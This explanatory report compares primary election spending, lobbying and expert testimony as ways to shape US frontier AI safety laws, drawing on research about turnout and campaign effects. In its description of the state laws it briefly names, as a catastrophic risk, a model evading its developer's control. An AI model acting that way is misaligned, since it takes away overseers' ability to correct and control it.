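# Primary spending, lobbying and technical testimony as ways to shape AI safety law: what each costs and how long it lasts

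## The AI laws in dispute and the three routes to influencing them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California enacted the first in the United States in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Over the same months, members of Congress argued about whether a federal law should override the state ones, and AI companies, their investors and AI safety advocates spent money to influence the outcome.

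They have three main routes. The first is spending on primaries, the elections in which a party's voters choose its candidate. In a safe seat, where one party is almost certain to win the general election, the primary usually decides who takes office. The second is lobbying, which means persuading and helping legislators directly. The third is technical testimony, the expert evidence that lawmakers receive in hearings, briefings, commissioned reports or comments on a bill's text.

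### What the state laws require

The three laws share much of their wording. All of them cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They also address the same risk, a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do so, for instance, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

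California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days and may not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

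New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, funded by the large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. No other state had required such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois fines listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* match New York's.

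| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

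These laws are modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. But the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to lawmakers' estimate reported by Dougherty (2026).

### Preemption and the federal argument

Preemption happens when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can decide how much room to leave states. It can set a floor, which states may add to, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also preempts local law by barring cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

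Supporters of federal preemption say that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and confuses companies that work across state lines. Opponents reply that states can adopt guardrails faster than a gridlocked Congress and fit them to local needs. The Texas Tribune reported both positions, along with the first big attempt at preemption, in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to limit state AI laws through a budget bill. The provision, which failed in the Senate, would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at AI and put in their place what the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called "essentially nothing".

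On 11 December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would need a court or Congress to override the state laws. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so.

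In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal duties in exchange for three years of limits on the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors' *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize".

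A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, among other duties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The federal government could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that, in return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Safety advocates had mixed views of this bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the audits and enforcement powers but objected to the preemption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

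By September, senators were drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of this had become law by December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

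The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) notes. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any new version will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### Where the text of a bill can change

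Influencing a law costs least while it is still being written. The legislator who introduces a bill is its sponsor, but outside groups often supply the first draft. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source.

The bill then goes to committee. The chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, members can rewrite it, and most bills get no further. The FRONTIER Act went to both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), which gives opponents two places to slow it down.

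The whole chamber can amend the bill again on the floor, and because both chambers must pass identical text, each can reopen what the other has settled. Late changes can be large. The California Assembly amended SB 53 a week before its final vote, more than three months after the Senate first passed it. A single amendment can replace a bill's entire contents but keep its number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, for example, begins with an instruction to replace everything after the enacting clause.

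The bill then goes to the governor or the president, whose veto usually ends it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader predecessor of SB 53, in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). The threat of a veto can also lead legislators to change a bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to revise it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

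Legislators can amend or repeal a signed law in any later session, and agencies can fill in its details by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers. A small change to those definitions could matter more than the outcome of a long fight over a penalty clause.

### The legal vehicles for money and advice

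US law treats each way of paying for influence differently. Gifts to a candidate's own campaign face the tightest limits. In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and corporations could not give to federal candidates at all. States set their own limits for state races.

Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections, provided they do not coordinate their spending with a candidate. They supply most outside money, which is election spending by anyone other than the candidates' campaigns, and must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future is the largest industry-funded network. Its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.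 It favours a single national framework over separate state rules, and its affiliate American Mission buys advertisements in Republican primaries.

Advocacy nonprofits may lobby freely and may spend on elections as long as that is not their main purpose. They generally do not have to name their donors. A super PAC that takes money from a nonprofit must disclose the nonprofit's name, but the nonprofit's own donors can stay unknown. Public First Action, on the safety-funded side, is one such nonprofit. It wants states to keep their authority over AI, whistleblowers to be protected, and developers of advanced AI to be required to disclose what they are doing. Two super PACs aligned with it support candidates from both parties. Anthropic's $20 million gift to the group is publicly known because Anthropic announced it. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported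 that the gift is restricted to policy education, so it does not by itself show that Anthropic paid for any candidate's advertisements. By late June 2026, the two camps' super PACs had together spent more than $50 million on that year's elections, according to a count cited by Rogelberg.

Lobbyists must follow disclosure rules, but there is no cap on what a client may pay them. At the federal level, they must register and report every quarter on their clients, the issues they worked on and the money involved. States keep their own registers. Witnesses testify at a committee's invitation, and federal lobbying law does not count testimony before a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, so an expert who only testifies need not register. The two routes can overlap in practice, since a company's employee can testify as an invited witness on the same day that its registered lobbyists visit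 the same committee's staff.

### A common yardstick

To compare these routes one needs a common unit of effect. The natural one is a provision, such as the Illinois audit requirement, rather than a whole law, since the state laws overlap so heavily and much of the dispute is about particular clauses. The cost per point is the number of dollars needed to raise the probability that the provision becomes law by one percentage point. Dividing it by the number of years the provision can expect to stay in force, if it passes, gives the yardstick:

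**cost per point-year = (dollars per point of probability that a provision becomes law) ÷ (expected years it stays in force)**

A lower cost per point-year is better for the spender. In an invented example, a group spends $2 million lobbying for an audit clause and raises the clause's chance of passing from 30% to 35%, which works out to $400,000 per percentage point. Each point-year costs $100,000 if the clause would last four years and $40,000 if it would last ten. The expected life depends on the yearly risk of repeal or preemption. If the chance of losing the clause is a constant 25% each year, it lasts four years on average, and if the chance is 10%, it lasts ten.

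Estimating the cost per point for election spending takes an extra step, because the money raises a candidate's chance of winning and affects a provision only indirectly. Suppose $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 10 points, and electing this candidate instead of the rival would raise the provision's chance of passing by 2 points. The spending then raises the provision's chance by a tenth of 2 points, or 0.2 points, which works out to $5 million per point. A fair comparison also has to count any help the candidate may give other provisions over several terms.

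Opponents of a clause can use the same formula, counting the points they take off its chances. The formula measures how much influence a dollar buys but doesn't assess whether the clause is a good idea. It also treats weak and strong audit requirements alike unless the analyst calculates the cost of influencing each one separately.

The formula should use marginal cost, which is the cost of the next unit of effect given what people have already spent. Average cost is total spending divided by total effect. In the invented campaign below, a candidate starts with a 40% chance of winning.

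| Total spent | Chance of winning | Cost per point of the latest $100,000 | Average cost per point so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $200,000 | 54% | $25,000 | about $14,300 |
| $300,000 | 55% | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Of the $300,000 spent, the last $100,000 added one point, and the next $100,000 will probably add less, because most voters who were going to hear of the candidate already have. A donor who relied on the average of five points per $100,000 would expect it to add five.

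An additional briefing can also cost less than the average one. An organisation that pays $200,000 a year for an expert and an office, and $2,000 for each of twenty briefings, spends an average of $12,000 per briefing, but a twenty-first would cost only $2,000 more. That extra briefing may not change a vote. Public records of campaign and lobbying money mostly give totals, so dividing them by outcomes gives at best an average cost per outcome.

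## How low turnout gives small groups more weight

One reason to spend money on primaries is their low turnout. About four in five eligible voters don't vote in American midterm primaries, and the fewer people vote, the fewer votes a group needs to change the result.

### How many people vote in primaries

In the 2022 midterm primaries, 21.3% of eligible voters cast a ballot, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Nearly 80% of Eligible Voters Don't Participate in Primaries*. *2018 Primary Election Turnout and Reforms* (Fortier, Weil and colleagues, 2018) put primary turnout at 18.3% in 2010, 14.3% in 2014 and 19.9% in 2018. By comparison, 49% of eligible Americans voted in the November 2026 general election, the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century, according to Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats' Blue Wave* (2026).

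The primary turnout percentages combine both parties' contests. In 2018, 9.9% of eligible voters took part in Democratic primaries and 8.8% in Republican ones, so a candidate who won a bare majority in one party's primary typically had the votes of about one in twenty eligible voters. Turnout that year was 33% in Missouri, Montana, Oklahoma and Wyoming but 9% in Virginia and 3% in New York. Fortier and colleagues think New York's turnout was so low because the state held its federal and state primaries on separate days, with no contested statewide race on the federal ballot.

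The 2026 figures come mainly from a Washington Post analysis of 990 races in 25 states over three election cycles, published on 22 June, according to Political Wire's *Democratic Turnout Is Up, Even in Republican Districts* (2026). The Daily Beast (2026), citing the same analysis, reported a median of about 72,000 votes in contested Democratic House primaries and 64,000 in Republican ones. The two parties' medians were level in earlier midterms, at about 52,000 votes in 2022 and 43,000 in 2018. The June figures leave out states that voted later, including Michigan, where Democrats cast 1.5 million ballots in August, a midterm record for the state, according to AP's *Democratic primary turnout soared in some states* (2026).

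Close contests explain only part of the rise. In North Carolina, the former governor Roy Cooper effectively ran unopposed for the Democratic Senate nomination, yet his race drew 827,000 votes, up from 619,000 in 2022, as NOTUS's *‘Rage Turnout’ Ahead?* reported. In Texas, about 24% of registered voters took part in the two parties' primaries, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The Texas percentages look higher than the national ones partly because they are shares of registered voters, a smaller group than eligible voters. A donor can't count on electorates this large in a later midterm, since turnout fell by four points between 2010 and 2014.

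### Why the primary settles most House seats

Low primary turnout matters most in safe seats, where the dominant party's primary in effect decides who wins. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *2022 Primary Turnout* gives two reasons safe seats are so common: supporters of the same party tend to live near one another, and mapmakers often favour one side. Competitive seats have become scarcer since the 1970s, in state legislatures as well as in Congress. Several states redrew their maps in 2025 and 2026, an effort President Trump started, and the number of competitive House seats fell further, according to NPR's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026).

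Before the November 2026 election, the Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, listed 366 of the 435 House seats (84%) as solidly Democratic or Republican (Griffiths 2026, *Election Day Is November 3. For 390 House Seats, It's Already Over*). Unite America, which campaigns for primaries open to all voters, counts more seats as safe. Its tracker, *The Primary Problem*, lists 383 (88%), though Griffiths took a figure of 390 from it in mid-September. Unite America put the share at 83% in 2022 and 87% in 2024. The 2026 counts are all forecasts, and Democrats won some unexpected victories that November, so a few of these seats may have been less safe than they looked.

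Unite America also estimates that only 9.4% of voting-age Americans voted in the primaries that settled those seats, up from 7% in 2024. Part of that rise comes from a smaller denominator, which fell from 260 million people in 2024 to 240 million in 2026. With 260 million in both years, the 2026 figure would be 8.7%.

Many safe seats offer an outside group no opening. Sherman (2026), in *Crowning Congress*, counted 147 House candidates in 2026 who faced no meaningful competition in either the primary or the general election. Excluding their seats leaves roughly 220 to 240 safe seats where the dominant party's voters had some choice, and in many of those a familiar incumbent faced a little-known challenger.

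Small groups have the best chance to influence a primary when no incumbent is running. Hirano and Snyder (2014) argue that primaries matter most in open seats, within the party that is likely to win. They also found that voters in these primaries tend to choose better-qualified candidates when they have the chance, which should limit how much a group can help a weak candidate.

Open seats attract crowded fields, in which a candidate can win with far less than half the vote. *Fewest votes wins* (Huang and Otis, 2026) counts 125 candidates who won congressional or statewide primaries in 2026 without a majority. That is the most since FairVote, the voting-reform group that published the count, began keeping track.

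### Why small groups organise, and whom they approach

A group must organise before it can benefit from low turnout. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with a lot at stake organise more readily than many people with a little at stake. When a law changes, everyone it helps gets the benefit, including those who did nothing to change it. Each person therefore weighs all the time and money they would contribute against their own small share of the gain. In a large group, one person's help also makes almost no difference to the outcome, so each person is better off leaving the work to others. If everyone reasons this way, the group never organises, even when its members would together gain much more than they put in.

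A small group can overcome the free-rider problem because one member's share of the benefit may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. Suppose a safety clause would cost five AI companies $20 million a year each, and a $5 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by 30 percentage points. Each company would save an expected $6 million a year, so any one of them would come out ahead by paying for the campaign alone. Now suppose the clause is worth $1 a year to each of 100 million people. Their total gain equals the companies' total loss, but an equally effective campaign for the clause would be worth only 30 cents a year to each person, which is too little for almost anyone to organise one.

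Olson thought that large groups can succeed by offering something only members receive, such as insurance, or by making membership compulsory, as some trade unions have. He also thought that his theory explained economic interests better than philanthropic causes, which matters in the AI dispute because the safety-funded side draws on donors whose motive need not be commercial. One wealthy donor who cares enough can pay for a campaign alone, as a company does in the example.

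*Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) shows why unorganised voters can matter, though Olson's argument could suggest that they have no influence. In its model, organised groups offer legislators campaign contributions in return for policies that enrich the groups, and voters offer votes in return for policies they like. Legislators want both because they help them win re-election. A legislator who serves a group gives up time, and loses votes if constituents dislike the policy. The contribution needed to make up for these losses is the legislator's "supply price". It is lower for a legislator who can deliver the policy easily, for example because she sits on the relevant committee, and higher for one whose voters object.

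Suppose backing a policy would lose one legislator 2,000 votes and another none, and both believe $100 of advertising wins back one vote. The first needs $200,000 just to win back the lost votes, while the second needs only enough to compensate her for her time, so a group seeking support for the policy will go to the second. In general, groups look for legislators whose voters do not care about the policy either way, which gives voters who do care some protection even if they never organise.

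A member of Congress with a safe seat mostly fears losing votes in the primary. According to 2018 research by Elaine Kamarck and James Wallner, cited by the Bipartisan Policy Center, members pay particular attention to their primary voters when Congress takes up a controversial issue. On Denzau and Munger's reasoning, the price of a legislator's help on AI depends on whether tens of thousands of primary voters have a view about it. If few do, the help is cheap for both the industry-funded and safety-funded sides. Either side could raise the other's price by making the issue better known. But the model concerns which legislators groups will approach, and does not show that contributions change votes in practice.

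### What school elections show

School board elections provide a test of whether low turnout favours organised groups. Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, chose them because teachers' unions are usually the strongest group involved and want something easy to measure, higher pay. Some school districts vote on the same day as state and national elections (on-cycle), while others vote on a separate date (off-cycle), when far fewer people turn out.

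Anzia expected the separate date to help unions in two ways. First, teachers have a strong reason to vote whatever the date, while many other people will not make an extra trip, so teachers form a larger part of an off-cycle electorate. Second, the union's work in getting supporters to the polls has more effect when fewer people vote. In her example, 500 extra votes are much more likely to decide a race with 10,000 ballots, where they make up 5% of the total, than one with 40,000, where they make up 1.25%.

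Her data came from a federal survey of 4,421 school districts in 2003–04, which recorded what each district paid teachers with particular qualifications and experience. This let her compare like with like, whereas average pay also depends on how senior a district's teachers happen to be. Off-cycle districts paid more at every level she reported:

| Teacher | Extra pay in off-cycle districts |
|---|---|
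| Bachelor's degree, no experience | 1.5% |
| Master's degree, ten years' experience | 3.8% |
| Top of the pay scale | 4.2% |

The premium rises with seniority, as one would expect if unions listen most to their senior members. In Minnesota, at turnout of around 10% of registered voters, a five-point drop in turnout was also associated with about 0.7% higher average teacher pay. The average district spends about 40% of its current budget on instructional salaries, so a 3% premium takes up a little over 1% of the budget.

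Firefighters seem to benefit in the same way. *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, a Stanford dissertation, extended the approach to city elections in California and found that firefighters were paid more in cities that voted off-cycle.

Comparing districts at one moment can't rule out that places with strong unions were more likely to keep separate election dates. Texas provides a better test because a 2006 state law forced about a fifth of its school districts to move their elections to the national election day. Those districts then gave teachers smaller raises, which supports Anzia's reading. Local votes on school taxes support it less, because low-turnout dates bring out a different mix of voters, with many more older people, but the difference is usually too small to change the result.

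The findings apply only partly to AI-funded groups. Teachers live and vote in the districts where their unions campaign, while a super PAC financed by technology investors has almost no members there and has to bring out or persuade other people. Anzia also reasons that when groups with opposite aims compete, low turnout favours whichever is larger and better organised. A race in which both AI camps spend heavily is therefore quite unlike a school board election with one dominant union, and some of each side's spending may cancel out the other's.

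### How many votes make a percentage point

One percentage point is 700 votes in a primary with 70,000 voters and 3,000 votes in a general election with 300,000. For a midterm, 300,000 voters is on the high side. Ballots and turnout in 2018 imply about 535,000 eligible voters per House district, so 49% turnout would produce around 260,000 votes.

The number of voters a campaign needs to gain one percentage point depends on whether they would have voted anyway. In a primary with 70,000 votes, if 700 voters switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gainer's share rises by one point and the rival's falls by one, so the gap between them changes by two points. It takes more people if they would otherwise have stayed at home, because each new ballot also adds to the total. A candidate with half of the 70,000 votes would need about 1,430 new supporters to reach 51%.

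| Election | Votes cast | Switchers needed to go from 50% to 51% | New supporters needed to go from 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzia's small local race | 10,000 | 100 | about 200 |
| Median contested House primary, 2018 | 43,000 | 430 | about 880 |
| Typical contested House primary, 2026 | 70,000 | 700 | about 1,430 |
| House general election | 300,000 | 3,000 | about 6,120 |

A bloc of 5,000 people who always vote, and vote for the same candidate, would cast 7% of the ballots in the 70,000-vote primary and under 2% in the general election. The 2026 surge in turnout reduced the bloc's share of the primary vote, which would have been nearly 12% in the median contested House primary of 2018.

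In a crowded primary, a small number of voters can decide the result. If the top three candidates in a 70,000-vote primary finish with 28%, 26% and 24%, the leader is 1,400 votes ahead of the runner-up, and the result would reverse if slightly more than 700 of the leader's voters switched to the runner-up.

Some state races are even smaller, which matters because the frontier AI laws passed so far are state laws. An Illinois House district has about 109,000 residents, and a contested primary there may well draw fewer than 10,000 votes. But each California state senator represents more people than a member of Congress, so the advantage of a small electorate largely disappears there.

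### Who primary voters are and how easily they change their minds

*On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates* (Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues, 2020) combined official turnout records with five surveys from 2008 to 2014. It found that primary voters resembled the rest of their party's voters in demographics and policy views, although people often picture them as extremists. The resemblance held whether or not the primary was open to people outside the party.

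Ferrer (2026), in *Open vs. Closed Primaries*, used state voter files going back to 2000 and found that primary voters are 61 years old on average, compared with 55 for general-election voters and 48 for all eligible voters. In the average state, people with no party affiliation make up 10% of the primary electorate, 22% of the general electorate and 34% of eligible voters. Cerrone (2026), in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, found a similar gap in 2024, when independents were 39% of voting-age Americans but 11% of voters in the primaries that decided House seats.

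Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ferrer and Cerrone compare primary voters with the whole electorate, including independents and the other party, while Sides and colleagues compare them with their own party. Ferrer also uses party affiliation, rather than measured opinions, to infer that centrists are scarce in primaries. The question is still open, since by some estimates primary voters differ even from their own party's general-election supporters in almost every House district. Ferrer considers the earlier research inconclusive because it mostly relied on a few election years and small surveys.

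If Sides and colleagues are right, low turnout helps an organised group mainly by reducing the number of votes it needs. Primary voters would still have opinions typical of the party's voters, so a group whose position is unpopular with the party's voters in general could not expect more sympathy in the primary.

The people who do vote may also be harder to influence. A campaign gains nothing by reminding someone who votes in every primary, and many regular voters follow politics closely and have already made up their minds. Anzia accepts that this could make persuasion less effective when turnout is low, but she notes that a group also has fewer people to reach and fewer campaigns competing for their attention on the same day. She left the net effect as an open question. Primaries may help persuasion in another way, because all the candidates belong to one party. Unlike in most general elections,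 voters cannot use the party label to choose between them and may hold their preferences more loosely.

To gain a point by persuasion, a group must win over one voter in a hundred in either election, but it has 70,000 people to reach in the primary and 300,000 in the general. If reaching each voter costs the same in both, a point is cheaper to gain in the primary unless its voters are more than four times as hard to persuade. Letters and online advertisements aimed at known primary voters come closest to that equal cost. Television costs more per primary voter because stations charge for the whole audience, including the many viewers who will not vote in the primary.

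## What campaign money buys in a primary

Low turnout reduces the number of votes a group needs to win. Advertising and canvassing change very few minds in general elections but seem to work better in primaries, although fewer studies have measured this. Money usually has more effect when the candidate spends it than when a super PAC does.

### Persuasion without a party label

In a general election, most voters can learn what they need to know from the party label. Someone who usually votes Democratic will agree with the Democratic candidate on most issues, so a leaflet about the Republican's record gives her little reason to switch. Primary voters can't rely on the label, and many of them know little about any of the candidates, so a campaign can tell them something new.

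Kalla and Broockman (2017) tested this idea in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* by combining 49 field experiments on real campaigns. A typical experiment randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact and compared their choices with those of voters it left alone. The table shows the averages they found in earlier studies, in percentage points of vote share.

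| Setting | Estimates | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

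Late in a general election, campaigns persuade about one voter in 800. Earlier contact can move people for a short time, but the effect fades before they vote. Kalla and Broockman think that by the final weeks voters have already heard the main arguments from the news and return to their party. Persuasion does work on ballot measures, which carry no party label.

The average effect in primaries is very uncertain. Kalla and Broockman call it clear, but its confidence interval includes zero. The three largest estimates, between 18 and 42 points, all come from one imprecise study published in 2007. The two most precise estimates are 0.4 points for recorded phone calls and 1.4 points for mail. For an ordinary campaign, one or two points is a safer guess than the average.

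Two direct comparisons strengthen the case for spending in primaries. Working America, a canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman, had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary but on average none in the final weeks of the 2016 general election. The political scientist Alan Gerber ran five experiments with candidates' mail between 1999 and 2002, which J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* summarises. An incumbent's mailings in a congressional primary raised his margin by 2.7 points in the wards that received them, while an incumbent's mailings in a congressional general election had no effect. Kalla and Broockman's data include the primary result as 1.4 points, measured in vote share rather than margin.

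### Television and lesser-known candidates

None of those primary experiments tested television, where campaigns and super PACs spend much of their money. The best evidence on television comes from more than 4,500 general-election contests between 2000 and 2018. Some of the estimates compare neighbouring counties in the same state that are in different television markets, because their voters are much alike but see different numbers of ads. The table shows how much a candidate gained from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months of the campaign.

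| Office | Gain in vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

A House candidate who aired 1,000 more ads than the opponent would gain a little under one point. The gains are larger for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 47% of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, and ads reduced that share far more than the equivalent share for presidential candidates. The ads had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, so most of the gain seems to have come from persuasion.

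Primary candidates are often less well known than party nominees, which suggests that they would gain more from ads than House nominees do. This is an inference, because these figures cover only general elections.

### What one more vote costs

Published estimates of the cost of an extra vote range from about $50 to $365. A 2010 explainer in Slate collected several of them. The economists Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found an average of $145, according to an abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *How much does each vote cost a politician in campaign spending?*

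| Source of the estimate | Dollars per extra vote |
|---|---|
| Donald Green, mobilising voters, 2004 | $50 |
| Thomas Stratmann, House candidates, 2009 | $59 |
| Television, governor's races | about $125 |
| Bombardini and Trebbi, Congress | $145 |
| Slate, from Steven Levitt's study of House rematches | about $175 |
| Television, US Senate races | about $200 |
| Television, presidential races | about $365 |

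Dividing a campaign's spending by its votes gives a much lower figure. The average winner of a contested House race in 2008 spent about $7 per vote, but most of those voters would have backed their party's candidate anyway.

Researchers disagree partly because the effect of money is hard to separate from the reasons candidates raise it. Donors give more to candidates who look likely to win, which makes money look more effective than it is. Incumbents raise more when they are in trouble, which can make their spending look useless. Levitt tried to avoid both problems by studying rematches between the same two candidates, whose appeal should have changed little between elections. He found that doubling a campaign's spending won over only about 1% of voters.

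The estimates also measure different things. Green's $50 is the cost of getting one more person to the polls, while the television figures mostly reflect persuasion. Some of the figures are more than twenty years old, and advertising prices have changed since.

But Gerber's five experiments, which all tested mail using random assignment, suggest that much of the variation is real. A challenger for mayor in Connecticut gained one vote of margin for every 12 households that received his mailings. At a hypothetical $3 per household for the whole series, each vote of margin cost $36. At the same price, a vote in the congressional primary cost about $111, assuming one ballot per household. Incumbents' mail in the three general elections gained them no votes.

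In the 70,000-vote primary of the previous section, one point of vote share took 700 switchers, who would cost between $41,000 and $122,500 at $59 to $175 each. The yardstick measures cost per point of probability that an outcome happens, so these figures still need converting. *Why the Cost-Per-Vote Formula Needs to Change*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, similarly points out that going from 10% to 11% of the vote, or from 89% to 90%, does not change who wins.

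Suppose a candidate is tied in the polls, and the polling error on the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points. Persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from the opponent moves the margin by two points and raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. For a candidate who is 20 points behind, the same gain raises the chance from about 2.3% to 3.6%. If persuading those voters costs $100,000 in either race, each added percentage point in the chance of winning costs about $12,600 in the first race and $76,000 in the second.

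### Why early money matters

The political scientist Danielle Thomsen, who studied more than four decades of congressional fundraising, finds that early fundraising success brings a candidate more donors and media attention, according to an interview in the UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Money Signal* (2026). Winners who raised more also tend to get better committee assignments. In the Niskanen Center's *How the money chase governs our elections*, Thomsen explains that the first fundraising report matters most because it gives rivals, journalists and donors their first impression of a candidate's chances. The growing number of safe seats has made that first report more important.

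*Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (Bonica 2016) describes two ways early money affects a primary. Candidates who fall behind in fundraising in the first 90 days are more likely to drop out. Those who do well attract support from party committees and other professional organisations, which brings in still more money. A professional network can help a candidate raise money early. According to *Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?*, lawyers who are not incumbents raise money at twice the rate of other candidates in the first months, largely from other lawyers.

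Early donors may be good at recognising strong candidates, in which case their money would predict success without causing it. State legislators who run for Congress provide some evidence against this explanation. Those up for re-election at home drop out more often than those who are not, but only if they have raised little. The dropouts seem to be about as effective at lawmaking as those who stay. A lack of money therefore seems to push some capable candidates out of the race, although donors may still be responding to strengths that measures of lawmaking miss.

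*No Experience Required* found that from 2016 to 2020, political newcomers were more likely to win primaries when they received more early contributions from outside their district. In earlier elections, early money from inside the district was the best predictor of success. The change favours causes with supporters across the country, including AI safety and AI development.

A super PAC may not give money to a candidate's campaign. Individuals may give up to $3,500 each for a primary, so raising $1.05 million takes at least 300 donors. This gives a group with many members willing to donate an advantage over a single billionaire. The group must also choose when its members give, since early money helps a campaign look serious but the persuasion it buys may fade before election day.

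### How Cox estimates the effect of super PACs

Two court decisions made super PACs possible in 2010. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2024) estimates how much these groups affected House elections.

Cox estimates a model of the decisions that make up an election, using data from 2002 to 2018, because a simple comparison of elections before and after 2010 would also reflect changes in the candidates and the political climate. In the model, the incumbent first decides whether to run again and how moderate or extreme a position to take. Possible challengers then decide whether to run and what position to take. Before the primary, party committees, traditional PACs and super PACs choose which races to enter, and they and the candidates decide how much to spend. Primary voters choose the nominees, and the spending and voting repeat in the general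 election.

Everyone in Cox's model looks ahead. A super PAC considering a primary, for example, takes into account its candidate's chances in November against each opponent the other party might nominate. Cox therefore solves the model backwards, starting with the general election.

The voting part has a simple form. In each election Cox explains a candidate's support as

**ln(share voting for the candidate ÷ share not voting) = β₁√(campaign spending) + β₂√(super PAC spending) + β₃√(party and PAC spending) + other factors**

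where spending is relative to local advertising prices. The β values measure how effective each kind of spender is. The other factors include the candidate's position, incumbency and the district's past votes.

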